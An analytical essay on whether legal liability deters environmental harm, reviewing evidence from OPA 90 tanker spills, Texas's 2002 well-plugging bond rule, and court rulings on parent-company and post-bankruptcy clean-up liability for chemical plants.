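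Viladrich-Grau and Groves (1997), in *The Oil Spill Process*, studied how vessel owners respond to a higher chance of being monitored. They found that more enforcement reduced the number of spills and, to a smaller extent, their size. Homan and Steiner's model has no measure of monitoring, so if the Coast Guard watched ships more closely after 1990, the estimated effect of their post-1990 dummy variable would include any resulting reduction in spills.

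Viladrich-Grau and Groves also found that the expected fine had no effect. Although a fine and a damages claim both charge the owner for spilling, this finding is little evidence of whether a liability of $114m would deter spills, because the fines were so small. Cohen gives the statutory maximum before OPA 90 as $5,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of cleaning up a large spill, and he concluded from his own research that it was too low.

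Cohen also describes a more encouraging study from 2000 by Weber and Crew. They found that penalties ranged from $0.003 to $73.35 per litre, with the highest rates falling on small spills, and estimated that raising the fine for large spills from $1 to $2 a gallon would halve the amount spilled. If this is correct, owners respond strongly to the cost of spilling. OPA 90 raised that cost a great deal, with fines of up to $1,000 a barrel, or about $24 a gallon.

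The estimate looks too large. Exxon spent about $180 a gallon cleaning up the Exxon Valdez spill. Even if most clean-ups cost a fraction of that, one more dollar a gallon should not matter so much to an owner who already pays for the clean-up. Fines may have been higher in ports or years where the Coast Guard was also stricter in other ways, which would make the effect of fines look larger than it was.

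Penalties and monitoring may also work best together. *Agency Problems in Law Enforcement*, a study of the Coast Guard's oil spill programme, derives an optimal scheme that combines penalties for the amount of oil spilled with penalties for breaking the rules beforehand. OPA 90 similarly links the two by removing the liability limit for a spiller that broke a safety rule, so no regression could cleanly separate the effect of inspections from that of liability.

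### How much credit liability can take

The 63% fall overstates the effect of liability, because part of it continued an earlier decline and part matched improvements in other countries. Comparison with the rest of the world leaves a fall of somewhere between a fifth and three fifths that was specific to the US in the 1990s, and chance alone could explain the smaller figure. Any credit for that fall has to be divided among liability, monitoring, response plans, state law and the memory of the Exxon Valdez.

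The National Academies committee attributed the fall in 1991–1995 partly to the liability and other provisions of OPA 90 and to shipowners' greater awareness of what a spill could cost them. It also credited stricter checks by ports, tougher standards from the societies that certify ships, and better audits by the companies that charter them, but it did not say how much each cause contributed. Some of these causes may be effects of liability, since a company that fears a share of the blame has a reason to audit the ships it hires. According to Insurance Journal's *Oil Spills Dropped Dramatically Last Decade* (2022), a later report by the National Academies, published in 2022, concluded that regulation, technology and attention to safety would have helped to reduce oil pollution in North American waters if the Deepwater Horizon spill had not happened.

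The 1998 committee found that some major oil companies had left the tanker business, in large part to avoid the liability. Their exit could have increased the risk of spills, because independent owners took over much of the trade and many of them had less to lose. The fall in spills suggests that the shift did little harm, perhaps because the certificates required owners to have insurance.

Liability probably prevented some tanker spills in the 1990s. The main reason to think so is that spills fell too early for double hulls to explain the decline, and fell more steeply in US waters than elsewhere. The evidence doesn't support a percentage estimate of liability's effect.

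### A better study with existing data

Spills from dry-cargo ships offer a way to separate the effect of liability from that of the tanker rules. These ships carry enough fuel to cause a large spill, and OPA 90 raised their liability limit from $150 to $600 per gross ton. But they did not have to fit double hulls, and they needed no federal response plan until many years later. If large spills from cargo ships also fell in 1991–1995, and fell faster than abroad, neither rule could have caused the decline. *Analysis of U.S. Oil Spillage* (Etkin 2009) compiles spills from cargo ships and the tonnage those ships carried. A researcher would still have to allow for closer Coast Guard attention to all ships.

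The timing of the insurance requirement provides another test of whether liability reduced spills. The higher limits took effect in August 1990, but tanker owners did not have to show certificates for the new amounts until December 1994. Wealthy owners had a reason to take more care from 1990. Owners with few assets had much less reason until 1994, when insurers began to cover their liability and could charge more for a badly run ship. If liability reduced spills, they should have fallen first among wealthy owners and later among those with few assets. Better port patrols would probably have affected both groups at once.

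A third approach would compare each tanker's accident rate in US waters with its rate elsewhere. A tanker has the same hull and owner, and usually the same crew, in Houston as in Rotterdam, so a lower accident rate in Houston would have to be due to the location. This comparison would control for differences between fleets but not between ports, and it would miss any improvement that made a ship safer everywhere it sailed.

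All three studies should count spills of 1,000 gallons or more. Homan and Steiner's figures imply about 50 of these in 1990, so five years of data on each side of the act would be enough to detect a 30% fall, at least before dividing the spills by type of owner or ship. The main obstacle is measuring exposure. Homan and Steiner learned from the Army Corps of Engineers, which records US waterborne trade, that nobody can link cargoes to individual vessels before 1990, and that the links are incomplete until 1994. This would least affect the comparison of rich and poor owners, which mostly needs data from after 1990.

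## Oil and gas wells in Texas after bonds became compulsory

In March 2002, Texas began to require every oil and gas producer to post a bond against the cost of plugging its wells and cleaning up its pollution. The rule took effect for different producers in different months, and the state keeps separate records on each producer, so its effects are much easier to study than those of OPA 90. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses both facts to measure these effects. Producers already had a legal duty to plug their wells, and the bond only made it harder to escape that duty by going out of business.

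### How a driller could walk away from its wells

A well may produce for twenty years or more, yielding less as it ages. Once it stops producing, the operator should plug it with cement, because an open well can leak into groundwater. The cost of plugging therefore comes due when the well no longer earns anything. An operator that owns little else can close the company and leave an orphan well, meaning an unplugged well with no registered operator. Boomhower's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), reports that orphan wells caused 17% of the groundwater contamination from oil and gas that Texas detected between 1983 and 2008.

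Bankruptcy does not legally cancel a company's duty to plug its wells. IEEFA, an energy finance research institute, points out that clean-up obligations have high priority in bankruptcy. But that priority provides no money for plugging if the company has no assets. Texas could not make a well's previous operators plug it either. The law firm Graves Dougherty Hearon & Moody describes operators selling nearly exhausted leases to smaller ones, which pump the wells for a while, declare bankruptcy and leave them to the state.

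Of the 5,302 firms that produced oil or gas in Texas throughout 2001, most earned less than $1m that year, and a fifth earned no more than $33,000. Between 1990 and 2001, the smallest firms, which together produced a fifth of the state's output, left almost all of Texas's orphan wells and committed 95% of the rule violations, but had only 40% of the blowouts. In 2001 and 2002, the state failed to collect about two thirds of the penalties it imposed on producers, most often because the company had closed and had no assets.

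### What the bond rule required

Under a 1991 law, a firm with a clean record for four years could pay a "Good Guy Fee" of $100 a year instead of posting a bond, and firms did so at 76% of licence renewals between 1992 and 2001. Senate Bill 310, passed in June 2001, abolished the fee. Until 2004, a firm that could not get a bond could still pay the state 12.5% of the bond amount each year, but after that it had to post one.

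The basic bond was $2 per foot of well, or $6,600 for a well of average depth. A firm could instead post a single blanket bond of $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 wells, or $250,000 for 100 or more. A firm with 99 wells therefore needed a bond of only about $505 per well.

Producers could deposit their own cash, but 97% got their bonds from an insurer or a bank. The issuer, called a surety, promises to pay the state up to the bond amount if the producer fails to plug its wells or clean up its pollution. Unlike an ordinary insurer, the surety then tries to recover the money from the producer, so a producer that still has assets gains little by letting the surety pay.

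Sureties usually charged 1% to 2.5% of the bond amount per year. A firm with weak finances or a poor safety record might pay more than 10% or 15% and have to put up collateral. Boomhower calculated that bonds for five average wells might cost a low-risk firm $330 a year and a high-risk firm $2,475. The higher price would be 7.5% of revenue for a producer that takes in $33,000 a year.

### Why the renewal month works almost like a lottery

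Every producer must renew its operating licence each year with the Railroad Commission of Texas, the state's oil and gas regulator. The renewal month depends on when the firm first filed. Each firm had to post its bond at its first renewal in or after March 2002, so a firm that renewed in March needed one eleven months before a firm that renewed in February. A firm could not postpone the bond by renewing early, because the commission enforced the rule by the assigned month.

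The month in which a company happened to register should have little to do with how it ran its wells in 2002. In September of that year, some firms had bonds and others did not, but all faced the same oil price. The *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* compares firms across the twelve registration months and finds no significant difference in output or number of leases (a lease is a parcel of land on which a firm may drill, often with several wells). The comparison covers only a year, because every firm had passed its deadline after February 2003, so it can't show the rule's long-term effects.

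### Small producers left and sold their wells

Before the rule, about 10% of the firms due to renew their licences left the industry instead. That share rose by 5 to 7 percentage points in March 2002 and fell back once every firm had passed its first renewal under the rule. Exits had followed the same pattern after the 1991 law, rising from about 40 firms a month to more than 100, staying high for twelve months, and then dropping. A recession or an oil price shock would be unlikely to match the renewal cycle twice.

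The increase was about 10 percentage points in each of the two smallest fifths of firms, 5 points in the middle fifth, and close to zero in the largest. Using Louisiana producers as a comparison group, Boomhower found a similar overall increase of 7.5 points.

The firms that left in 2002 were the kind a surety would consider risky. For 22% of them, plugging all their wells would have cost more than two years' revenue, compared with 9.5% of the firms that stayed. They had also committed 42% more water-protection violations per well.

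Getting a bond also reduced production by about 5% among the smallest 80% of firms, relative to firms that did not yet need one. The same comparison in the three years before and the three years after, when renewing a licence brought no new requirement, shows a fall of 1%, which is not statistically significant.

During the rollout, 15.6% of the leases held by the smallest 60% of firms changed operator, compared with 9% in adjacent years. The extra sales came in the month of each firm's renewal deadline and the two months before it. For these firms' better leases, the rate rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. Boomhower concludes that most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, while some high-cost production, which may have been worth less than the harm it did, stopped.

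### Orphan wells and water pollution

Environmental harm is too rare to compare month by month between firms with and without bonds, so Boomhower compared several years before the rule with several years after it. These estimates therefore include the effects of anything else that changed in Texas, a weakness they share with Homan and Steiner's estimate for tankers. Where he had the data, he also made a difference-in-differences estimate with Louisiana as the comparison.

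| Outcome | Change in Texas | Change relative to Louisiana |
|---|---|---|
| Share of departing firms that left orphan wells | Down 4.7 points, from 7.9% | Down 4.6 points |
| Water-protection violations per lease | Down 24% | No estimate |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | Down 69% | Down 51% |

The evidence is best for orphan wells. Departing firms used to orphan about 0.08 wells for every lease they operated. From March 2003, by which time departing firms had been through a renewal under the new rule, the rate was about 0.025. The total fell from around 16 wells a month to around 3. Almost all of the change came from small firms, the ones the bonds should have affected. These figures come from a 2014 list of orphan wells that the state had not yet plugged. The state had had more time to plug wells orphaned earlier, so the list probably misses more wells from before the rule than after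 it, and the true fall may be larger.

The size of the bonds also makes a large effect on orphan wells plausible. The online appendix cites an average plugging cost of $5,600 per well in Texas, or about $23,000 when the state also cleaned up the site. Losing a $6,600 bond would therefore cancel out a large part of what an operator saved by walking away.

But firms that left during the rollout year never had to buy a bond. The small firms among them orphaned about as many wells per lease as small firms that had left earlier, and more firms were leaving, so the rule may have briefly increased the number of orphan wells.

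Boomhower estimates that the average orphan well does about $120,000 of damage, so 13 fewer orphan wells a month would be worth about $19m a year. Nearly all of that value comes from the small chance that an orphan well contaminates a water well, multiplied by the amount a survey suggests all Texan households together would pay to prevent it. He warns that the figure depends on many strong assumptions.

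The result for violations is weaker. Violations here are cases in which the commission shut down a lease for breaking its rules on water protection or on plugging inactive wells. The 24% fall is of borderline statistical significance, and Boomhower admits in his thesis that it is hard to distinguish a sudden drop from a smooth decline. The fall was concentrated among small firms, which makes fewer inspections a less likely explanation, because they would probably have lowered the count for all firms. Large drillers showed no meaningful change, according to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study.

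### Did the bonds prevent blowouts?

A blowout happens when drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, and a bad one can cost tens of millions of dollars. Of the outcomes in the study, blowouts are the closest to the disasters that are hardest to prevent through liability law, so it is very important to know how much the bonds reduced them. Blowouts fell by 69%, but the bonds probably caused only a small part of that fall.

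About half of the state's blowout records lack a drilling permit number, so Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to firms. He used monthly statewide totals instead, which can't show whether blowouts fell more among small firms than among large ones, or fell first among firms that already had bonds.

The thesis matches blowouts to firms as well as the records allow, and the result casts doubt on its main estimate. Before the rule, the smallest firms produced a fifth of all output and had 40% of blowouts. Even if bonds had prevented all of these, the total would have fallen by only 40%. The main estimate therefore implies that blowouts also became much rarer at larger firms, although the bonds had no visible effect on whether the largest firms stayed in business or how much they produced. The Louisiana comparison doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Its standard error implies a 95% interval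 from a 5% fall to a 97% fall, and even that interval is calculated as if one legal change in one state provided many months of independent evidence.

The timing is also hard to explain. The estimate dates the change from June 2001, when the law passed, rather than March 2002, when it took effect. Boomhower suggests that firms may have become more careful early to get cheaper bonds. But the commission did not publish a draft of the detailed rule until August 2001, and it withdrew that draft and issued another in November. Drillers across Texas are unlikely to have improved their control of wells within weeks of the vote. The exit of careless firms can't explain an early drop either, because the extra exits only began in 2002.

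The bonds were also tiny compared with the harm. Before the rule, there were about 0.008 blowouts per rig per month and a well took about 20 days to drill, so there was roughly one blowout for every 185 wells. For an operator with a $25,000 bond, a precaution that halved this risk would reduce expected claims on the bond by less than $70 per well. Premiums gave a stronger incentive, since the high-risk firm in the earlier example paid over $2,000 a year more than the low-risk one. The strongest incentive was the risk that no surety would sell the firm a bond, because the firm could then lose its licence.

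The estimated size of the fall also depends on the statistical model. In an earlier estimate in the thesis, blowouts relative to the number of wells being drilled fell by 67% if we assume they would otherwise have followed a steady trend, but by only 44% in a simple before-and-after comparison.

Boomhower looked for other causes and found that the commission's other rule changes in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural. But a list of rule changes wouldn't show changes in inspections, equipment or the experience of drilling crews. For example, if a drilling slowdown led contractors to lay off their newest crews first, blowouts per rig would fall without any change in the law.

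### Safer firms or different firms

Boomhower repeated the estimates in his thesis using only firms that were in business both before and after the rollout, to see whether pollution fell because firms became safer or because careless ones left. Among these firms, violations per well fell by 16%, compared with 19% among all firms, and blowouts fell by 62%, compared with 67%.

These figures suggest, though not strongly, that most of the improvement came from the firms that stayed. The estimates for violations are imprecise, and those for blowouts have the problems described above. The firms that stayed also bought wells from each other, so some wells may have passed from careless firms to careful ones.

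The orphan wells are easier to interpret. A firm with a bond had a reason to plug its exhausted wells and sell the others before it closed, and new operators took over 88% of the leases of firms that left in 2002. This required other companies to be willing to take the wells and able to look after them. In an industry without such companies, forcing out the weakest firms might leave more wells abandoned, at least at first.

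### Bonds that cover a fraction of the cost

Texas's bonds were among the highest in the major producing states, but they were still low. When the oil company Weatherly went bankrupt, Texas had to cover almost all of a $10m shortfall in the cost of plugging the company's wells, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. Weatherly had paid its top executives $8.6m the year before.

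In *Managing Environmental Liability*, Ho and Munnings compared required bonds with what 13 state agencies had spent on plugging orphan wells. For 11 of the 13 agencies, the required bond was less than the average cost of plugging a well. They recommend basing bonds on the factors that make a well expensive to plug, such as its depth, location and proximity to groundwater. A bill introduced in the Texas Legislature in 2025 would similarly tie some of the security that operators provide to the commission's estimate of what each well will cost to decommission.

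Federal bonds were lower still. The Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land for drilling, used to require at least $10,000 for a single lease or $25,000 for all of an operator's wells in a state, minimums last set in 1951 and 1960. By 2023 its bonds covered only about 5% of the average $71,000 cost of plugging a well and restoring the site, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026). The bureau could demand more than the minimum, but 82% of its bonds were set at the minimum.

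A 2024 rule raised the minimum bond to $150,000 for a single lease and $500,000 for a statewide bond. The median operator with a statewide bond has seven wells, and the new minimum would just cover their clean-up. The average is 66 wells, for which it would cover only 11% of the cost.

In June 2026, the Bureau of Land Management proposed returning to the old minimum bond amounts and invited comments until August 24 (*Oil and Gas Leasing*, 2026). It had also moved to give operators until June 2027, a year longer than planned, to increase their existing statewide bonds. The proposed $25,000 matches the Texas bond for up to ten wells in 2002, but it would pay for only about a third of the work at one average federal well. The fall in orphan wells in Texas is therefore little reason to expect $25,000 to be enough now.

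### What higher bonds would cost producers

Producers object that higher bonds are expensive and hard to obtain. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, reports that the Bureau of Land Management acknowledged small operators' concerns about the 2024 bond increase. In a New Mexico case over stricter bonding rules, Emerick (2025) predicted in rebuttal testimony that businesses would fail and assets would be stranded. The consultancy Opportune (2026) argues against requiring offshore producers to cover the full cost of plugging, on the grounds that taxpayers have very rarely had to pay for it.

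Texas producers made similar complaints in 2002. An opinion piece in a Midland newspaper warned that the bond rule could put "thousands of honest hardworking Mom and Pop operators out of business". About 300 to 400 firms left because of it, and on average they had worse records than the firms that stayed. Low-risk firms could buy bonds for a few hundred dollars a year. Opportune's point about taxpayers does not apply on land, where Congress has set aside about $4.7bn for orphan wells.

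But Texas's experience with small bonds does not show what a $500,000 bond would do. At the premiums sureties charged in Texas, such a bond would cost a low-risk firm $5,000 to $12,500 a year and a high-risk firm $75,000 or more. The median Texas producer earned between $114,000 and $344,000 in 2001, so even the low-risk premium could have hurt a careful firm of that size. Sureties might also demand more collateral for so large a bond. Boomhower notes that the costs of collateral and underwriting can exclude firms that would have operated safely and been worth keeping.

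The argument for much larger bonds is based on what happens without them, as with Diversified Energy. Macey, Baer and Drall (2026) report in *Too Liable To Regulate* that the company owned about 68,000 wells when they collected their data, more than the next five producers combined. They estimate that plugging the wells would cost $3.3bn to $3.8bn, while the company's revenue in 2023 was $1.05bn. About a quarter of the wells came from major producers, such as Chevron and EQT, which no longer expect to pay for plugging them.

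In 2021, Pennsylvania regulators agreed to let Diversified plug just 50 abandoned wells a year in the state. At that pace, plugging its existing wells there would take about 740 years. Macey and colleagues suspect that regulators avoid pressing such companies for fear of bankrupting them and inheriting the wells. They recommend bonds that cover the full cost of clean-up, backed by liquid assets set aside in advance.

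They also found that a bond can fail because the surety is financially weak. As coal mining declined, well-capitalised insurers stopped selling bonds for mine clean-up, and Indemnity National took over much of the market. It now backs about 70% of these bonds in West Virginia. When a large mine operator it covered laid off its workforce in 2020, the state decided not to claim on the bonds because it concluded that claiming would probably make Indemnity insolvent.

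## Chemical plants and hazardous waste when courts and states moved liability

Texas required drillers to show in advance that someone would pay to plug their wells. Courts can address the same problem by deciding whether a richer party, such as a parent company or a lender, loses money when a polluter can't pay. US courts ruled on this question for contaminated land in 1998 and 2009. Neither ruling came with new inspections or equipment rules, so their effects are easier to isolate than those of OPA 90.

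The 1998 ruling concerned the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), known as Superfund. Congress passed it in 1980, after chemicals seeped out of an old industrial dump at Love Canal in Niagara Falls, New York. The act makes the owners and operators of a contaminated site strictly liable for cleaning it up, even if the site closed long ago. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can order them to do the work, or do it and then claim the cost from them. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) cites figures that put the average clean-up at $43m. Love Canal took 21 years and $400m. If the polluter has disappeared or has no money, a public fund pays. Lyondell Chemical, Asarco and Chemtura each faced claims of more than $2bn, filed for bankruptcy, and paid only a fraction.

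### When a parent company had to pay

A parent company can normally lose only what it has invested in a subsidiary. CERCLA makes the "operator" of a site liable, but doesn't say when a parent counts as one. Before 1998, the federal appeals courts used three different tests.

| Test | When a parent was liable as an operator | Circuits | Share of plants in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to control | It had the power to control the polluter's activities | 4th, 8th, 9th | 28.5% |
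| Actual control | The subsidiary did not act independently, for example because the parent took part in its daily operations | 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 11th | 22% |
| Veil-piercing | Only if it had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud | 5th, 6th, 7th, 10th | 49.5% |

In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the two broader tests. A parent company is now liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself. Appointing the subsidiary's directors, approving its budgets and setting general policies do not count. The ruling gave parents in seven circuits more protection. It changed little in the other four, where courts had hardly recognised operator liability for parents, and if anything it exposed parents there slightly more.

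Suppose a subsidiary with $10m in assets has a 10% chance of leaving behind a site that costs $43m to clean up, and $1m of new equipment would halve that chance. If the parent must pay whatever the subsidiary can't, the equipment saves the group an expected $2.15m (5% of $43m), so it is worth buying. If the law protects the parent, the group can lose only the subsidiary's $10m, so the equipment saves an expected $500,000 and isn't worth buying. For a subsidiary with $100m in assets, the ruling makes no difference, because the subsidiary can pay for the whole clean-up. Bestfoods should therefore have increased pollution mainly at financially weak subsidiaries.

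### More waste and less investment

Akey and Appel tested this with the EPA's Toxic Release Inventory for 1994–2003, in which plants report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release every year. They concentrated on releases to the ground, such as waste put in landfills or injection wells, because these are what CERCLA clean-ups mostly deal with. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. The main regression has this form:

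log(1 + pounds released) = plant effect + parent-year effect + chemical-year effect + *b* × Bestfoods

"Bestfoods" equals 1 from 1999 onward for plants in the seven circuits where parent companies gained protection. With the parent-year effect, the regression compares plants owned by the same company in different circuits, so company-wide cost-cutting can't explain the result. The chemical-year effect removes changes common to all users of a chemical, such as a cheap new substitute.

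| Outcome | Change relative to the other circuits |
|---|---|
| Releases to the ground, all subsidiaries | Up 5% to 9% |
| Releases to the ground, subsidiaries of listed companies | Up about 17% |
| Changes to production processes that reduce pollution | Down 15% to 17% |
| Production and employment | No clear change |

Plants seem to have polluted more because they invested less in prevention, not because they produced more. In the opening section's terms, they took less care without reducing their activity. Akey and Appel suggest this is because clean-up and prevention involve large fixed costs, which don't affect the most profitable level of output.

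The effect was also larger where the theory predicts. The estimate of *b* was nearly 0.09 among subsidiaries that were slower than the median to pay their suppliers, and slightly negative among the rest. It was also about three times as large for parents closer to financial distress as for healthier ones. These comparisons deserve some caution because, as Akey and Appel warn, plants in the two sets of circuits differed in other ways within these smaller groups.

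Share prices offer only weak evidence that investors expected the ruling to matter. Shares in parent companies with many plants in the affected circuits gained about 1% relative to others in the week or two after the Supreme Court heard the case in March 1998. But there was no clear difference over the three days around the hearing, or when the court announced its decision in June.

### Does the result survive checking?

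The most convincing check uses plants with no parent company. Bestfoods didn't add to their protection from liability, so their releases shouldn't have changed, and they didn't. A regional recession or a shift in local attitudes to pollution would probably have changed releases at these plants too.

Akey and Appel also found that:

- releases in the two groups of circuits followed similar paths before the ruling;
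- the result stayed significant whichever circuit they left out;
- comparing only states on either side of a boundary between the two groups gave similar estimates;
- releases to air and water, which CERCLA clean-ups mostly don't cover, showed no significant change.

Companies probably didn't move waste from one circuit to another on a large scale, which would have exaggerated the effect. Adding up each company's releases of a chemical across all its plants gave similar estimates.

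The study has about half a million observations but only eleven circuits, and the law changed for a whole circuit at once. Akey and Appel allowed plants in the same circuit to share unexplained shocks when they calculated their margins of error, but that correction is unreliable with so few circuits. A permutation test would be a useful addition, since there are 330 ways to choose seven circuits out of eleven.

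I think the bigger problem is the meaning of "5% to 9%".

The outcome is the logarithm of one plus the pounds released, because more than four in five observations are zero. This gives great weight to plants that start from zero. A plant that goes from burying no waste to 2,000 pounds raises the outcome by 7.6. One that goes from 2 million pounds to 4 million raises it by only 0.7, though it adds a thousand times as much waste. If the inventory used tons instead of pounds, the two increases would count equally. Akey and Appel report that adding 1,000 pounds instead of 1 made no material difference, but the estimate still isn't a percentage change in total waste.

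A Poisson regression does estimate the change in total pounds. Fitting one to the data that Akey and Appel released, using the simplest version of their model, gives a fall of about 5% instead of a significant rise. The 95% interval runs from a 27% fall to a 25% rise, so this result is compatible with their estimate, with no effect, and with a moderate fall. The interval is so wide partly because a few enormous landfills account for much of the total.

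Poisson regression isn't always the better choice either. In *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance*, Capponi and Qu (2025) show that it can perform poorly when data contain many zeros and some observations vary much more than others. It performed nearly as well as the best model on their corporate default data, but not on their patent or credit rating data. They recommend cross-validation, which means fitting each model to part of the data and choosing the one that best predicts the rest.

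The finding on investment avoids this problem because it depends only on whether a plant changed its process, but it has a different weakness. In 1997, plants in the affected circuits made such changes for 7.7% of their chemicals, compared with 6.1% elsewhere. The gap narrowed after Bestfoods, as would be expected if stronger liability had caused it. But it might also have narrowed anyway if the affected plants had just finished an unusually busy period of investment.

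Bestfoods likely reduced care at some plants, especially those whose owners had the least to lose. It is much less certain how much more waste went into the ground.

### Clean-up duties that survive bankruptcy

The 2009 ruling increased liability. Millions of gallons of oil lay beneath Hartford, Illinois, polluting the groundwater and sending fumes into houses, according to ELR's *United States v. Apex Oil Co* (2009). The oil came from a refinery that a predecessor of Apex Oil had owned. The predecessor had filed for bankruptcy in 1987. Bankruptcy cancels many old debts, and Apex argued that it had also cancelled the duty to clean up the oil. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, disagreed. That left Apex with a $150m clean-up, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2010, as Mondaq's *Supreme Court Lets Stand Seventh Circuit Ruling on Discharging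 RCRA Cleanup Orders* reported.

The ruling gave lenders a reason to care about their borrowers' pollution. Suppose a bankrupt company is worth $50m before clean-up costs, owes a bank $40m, and has a site that needs a $30m clean-up. If bankruptcy cancels the clean-up duty, the bank can recover its whole loan. If the duty survives, only $20m is left for creditors, and the bank loses at least half its loan. A bank that foresees this may insist on safer waste disposal before it lends.

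According to NYU Law's *Better Living Through Bankruptcy*, New York University law professor Michael Ohlrogge found that companies operating only within the Seventh Circuit afterward cut their on-site toxic releases by 12% to 30%, and that many of their lenders wrote stricter conditions about toxic waste into loans. This agrees with Akey and Appel, since releases rose when the law made a polluter's insolvency cheaper for its parent and fell when the law made it more expensive for lenders.

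Ohlrogge's comparison is less reliable, though, because the law changed in only one circuit. The ruling came during a deep recession, and if factory output fell more in the Midwest than elsewhere, releases there would have fallen more even without the ruling. A plant can also reduce its on-site releases by sending waste elsewhere, which is an improvement only if the other site handles it better.

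*Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) looked for effects of the same case on listed companies. It compared heavy emitters of the relevant pollutants with other plants, and companies close to default with financially healthier ones. Another version, *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities*, reports that financially stressed companies with these liabilities paid more to borrow, did more to prevent pollution, and reduced the relevant emissions. It describes the effect as nationwide. If so, Ohlrogge's comparison companies may also have become more careful, in which case his estimate would be too low.

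The finance economist Laura Starks questioned the study's finding that heavy polluters close to bankruptcy cut their toxic releases by 19.48%, which seemed very large to her. The study dates the change to the lower court's decision in 2008, as the recession was taking hold and months before a new administration stepped up enforcement against hazardous waste. Stricter enforcement would have affected heavy polluters more than others even without the ruling. This objection applies less to Ohlrogge's study, because a national enforcement drive would also have affected plants outside the Seventh Circuit.

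In a separate study of about 350 companies that went bankrupt, Ohlrogge found that excessive water pollution was 50% higher as bankruptcy approached, and that serious violations rose by 80%. Pollution returned to its earlier level once the companies filed. His interpretation, according to NYU Law, is that bankruptcy shifts control from owners with little left to lose to creditors who still have something to protect. The pattern fits the judgment-proof problem but doesn't prove that it was the cause, because a company short of cash may also put off repairs it would like to make, and bankruptcy can bring in new money or new owners.

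### Routine waste and accidents

If Bestfoods increased buried waste by 5%, it doesn't follow that explosions increased by 5%, or at all. A plant buries waste deliberately, year after year, and knows roughly how much it has buried, whereas nobody intends an explosion and managers may think one impossible. Everyday injuries turned out to be a poor guide to major accidents at chemical plants, and landfill waste is probably a worse one.

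The studies can still show how companies respond to distant liabilities. Like the cost of a disaster, the cost of a contaminated site is uncertain, may arrive many years later, and can exceed everything the responsible firm owns. Bestfoods changed only the part of that cost above the subsidiary's own assets, yet plants appear to have reduced their investment within five years. That counts against the idea that companies ignore remote liabilities. It is weaker evidence about how they respond to an accident with a 1% yearly chance, because a company has to believe a risk is real before it can respond.

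Alberini and Austin's *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002) is more relevant here because it covers accidental releases. It examined states that made polluters strictly liable and, according to Akey and Appel, found that strict liability was associated with fewer environmental accidents. Akey and Appel also cite a 2002 study by Stafford as linking strict liability to better compliance with hazardous-waste rules.

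This evidence is harder to interpret than evidence from a Supreme Court ruling, however, because states choose their own laws and may do so after bad spills or while tightening inspections. Total accidents could also fall while accidents at small firms rise, if larger companies hand them the most dangerous work. Strict liability should deter small firms least.

Liability may fail to deter even a company that can pay damages. Akey and Appel cite Shapira and Zingales (2017), who studied the chemical company DuPont and argued that firms are well aware of their liability for pollution but sometimes pollute anyway.

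### Moving the risk to firms that cannot pay

In the earlier example, a group whose parent is liable spends $1m on equipment and expects to pay $2.15m for clean-up, a total of $3.15m. If it can put the plant in a subsidiary that has $10m, and the parent isn't liable for the clean-up, it skips the equipment and expects to lose only $1m. The move saves the group $2.15m. Without the equipment, the expected cost of clean-up doubles to $4.3m, of which $3.3m falls on other people. A rich company gains more from moving the plant when its own liability is stricter.

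Selling the plant to a small independent firm works in much the same way, and is easier when harm takes years to appear. If waste takes twenty years to reach a water supply, a small firm can pay out its profits and close before anyone sues.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) argued in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* that the risk of very large liabilities leads big companies to divest hazardous stages of production. If so, small firms should multiply in hazardous industries. But that growth would be only indirect evidence, because it could have many other causes, such as cheaper equipment or a fashion for outsourcing. Convincing evidence would have to show that hazardous work moved when and where liability increased, and that the small firms taking it on were less careful. Counting small firms can also miss the problem, since a parent protected by *Bestfoods* can keep both the plant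 and its profits.

Avoidance of liability seems to depend on whether the new operator must prove it can pay. In Texas, compulsory bonds moved wells in the opposite direction, from small producers to larger ones.

Large companies have enough subsidiaries to separate their risks. Lee and Bansal studied 7,400 business locations belonging to the 67 largest US chemical groups, and 6% of those locations did highly polluting work. These sites tended to sit far below the parent in the corporate structure, and each extra layer was associated with 39% more toxic emissions, according to a 2024 summary by the Strategic Management Society.

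This correlation could arise even if nobody is avoiding liability, because head offices belong to parent companies and factories, which pollute more, belong to operating subsidiaries. The pattern also depended on where the parent had its headquarters, which is more suggestive. When the parent was based in a state with weak environmental rules, polluting sites were about as likely to belong to the parent as to a distant subsidiary, but in strict states they became more likely with each layer of subsidiaries. Still, groups based in strict states may differ in other ways, such as having bought more of their factories from other companies. To show that liability caused the layering, a study would need to find that companies changed their structure after the law changed.

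Bestfoods provides such a change, but the evidence from it is mainly about how much care firms took rather than whether they restructured. Akey and Appel found less investment in existing subsidiaries and no sign that parents had moved pollution between plants. They also found that the share of subsidiaries with a high-risk credit score, which averaged 4.3%, rose by about one percentage point in the affected circuits. Parents may have left these subsidiaries with less money because a subsidiary's insolvency now cost the parent less, though the extra pollution could also have damaged the subsidiaries' finances.

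The Brownfields Act of 2002 provides another natural experiment. It exempted buyers of industrial land from liability for earlier pollution, which made contaminated sites easier to sell. *Redeploying Dirty Assets* (Chen, 2025) uses the act to study how the ability to sell such assets affects pollution. The act affected some firms much more than others (*Pollution*, in the research newsletter Plausibly Exogenous, 2025), so the less affected firms can serve as a comparison group. If the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, this design can support a causal conclusion, while Lee and Bansal's cannot.

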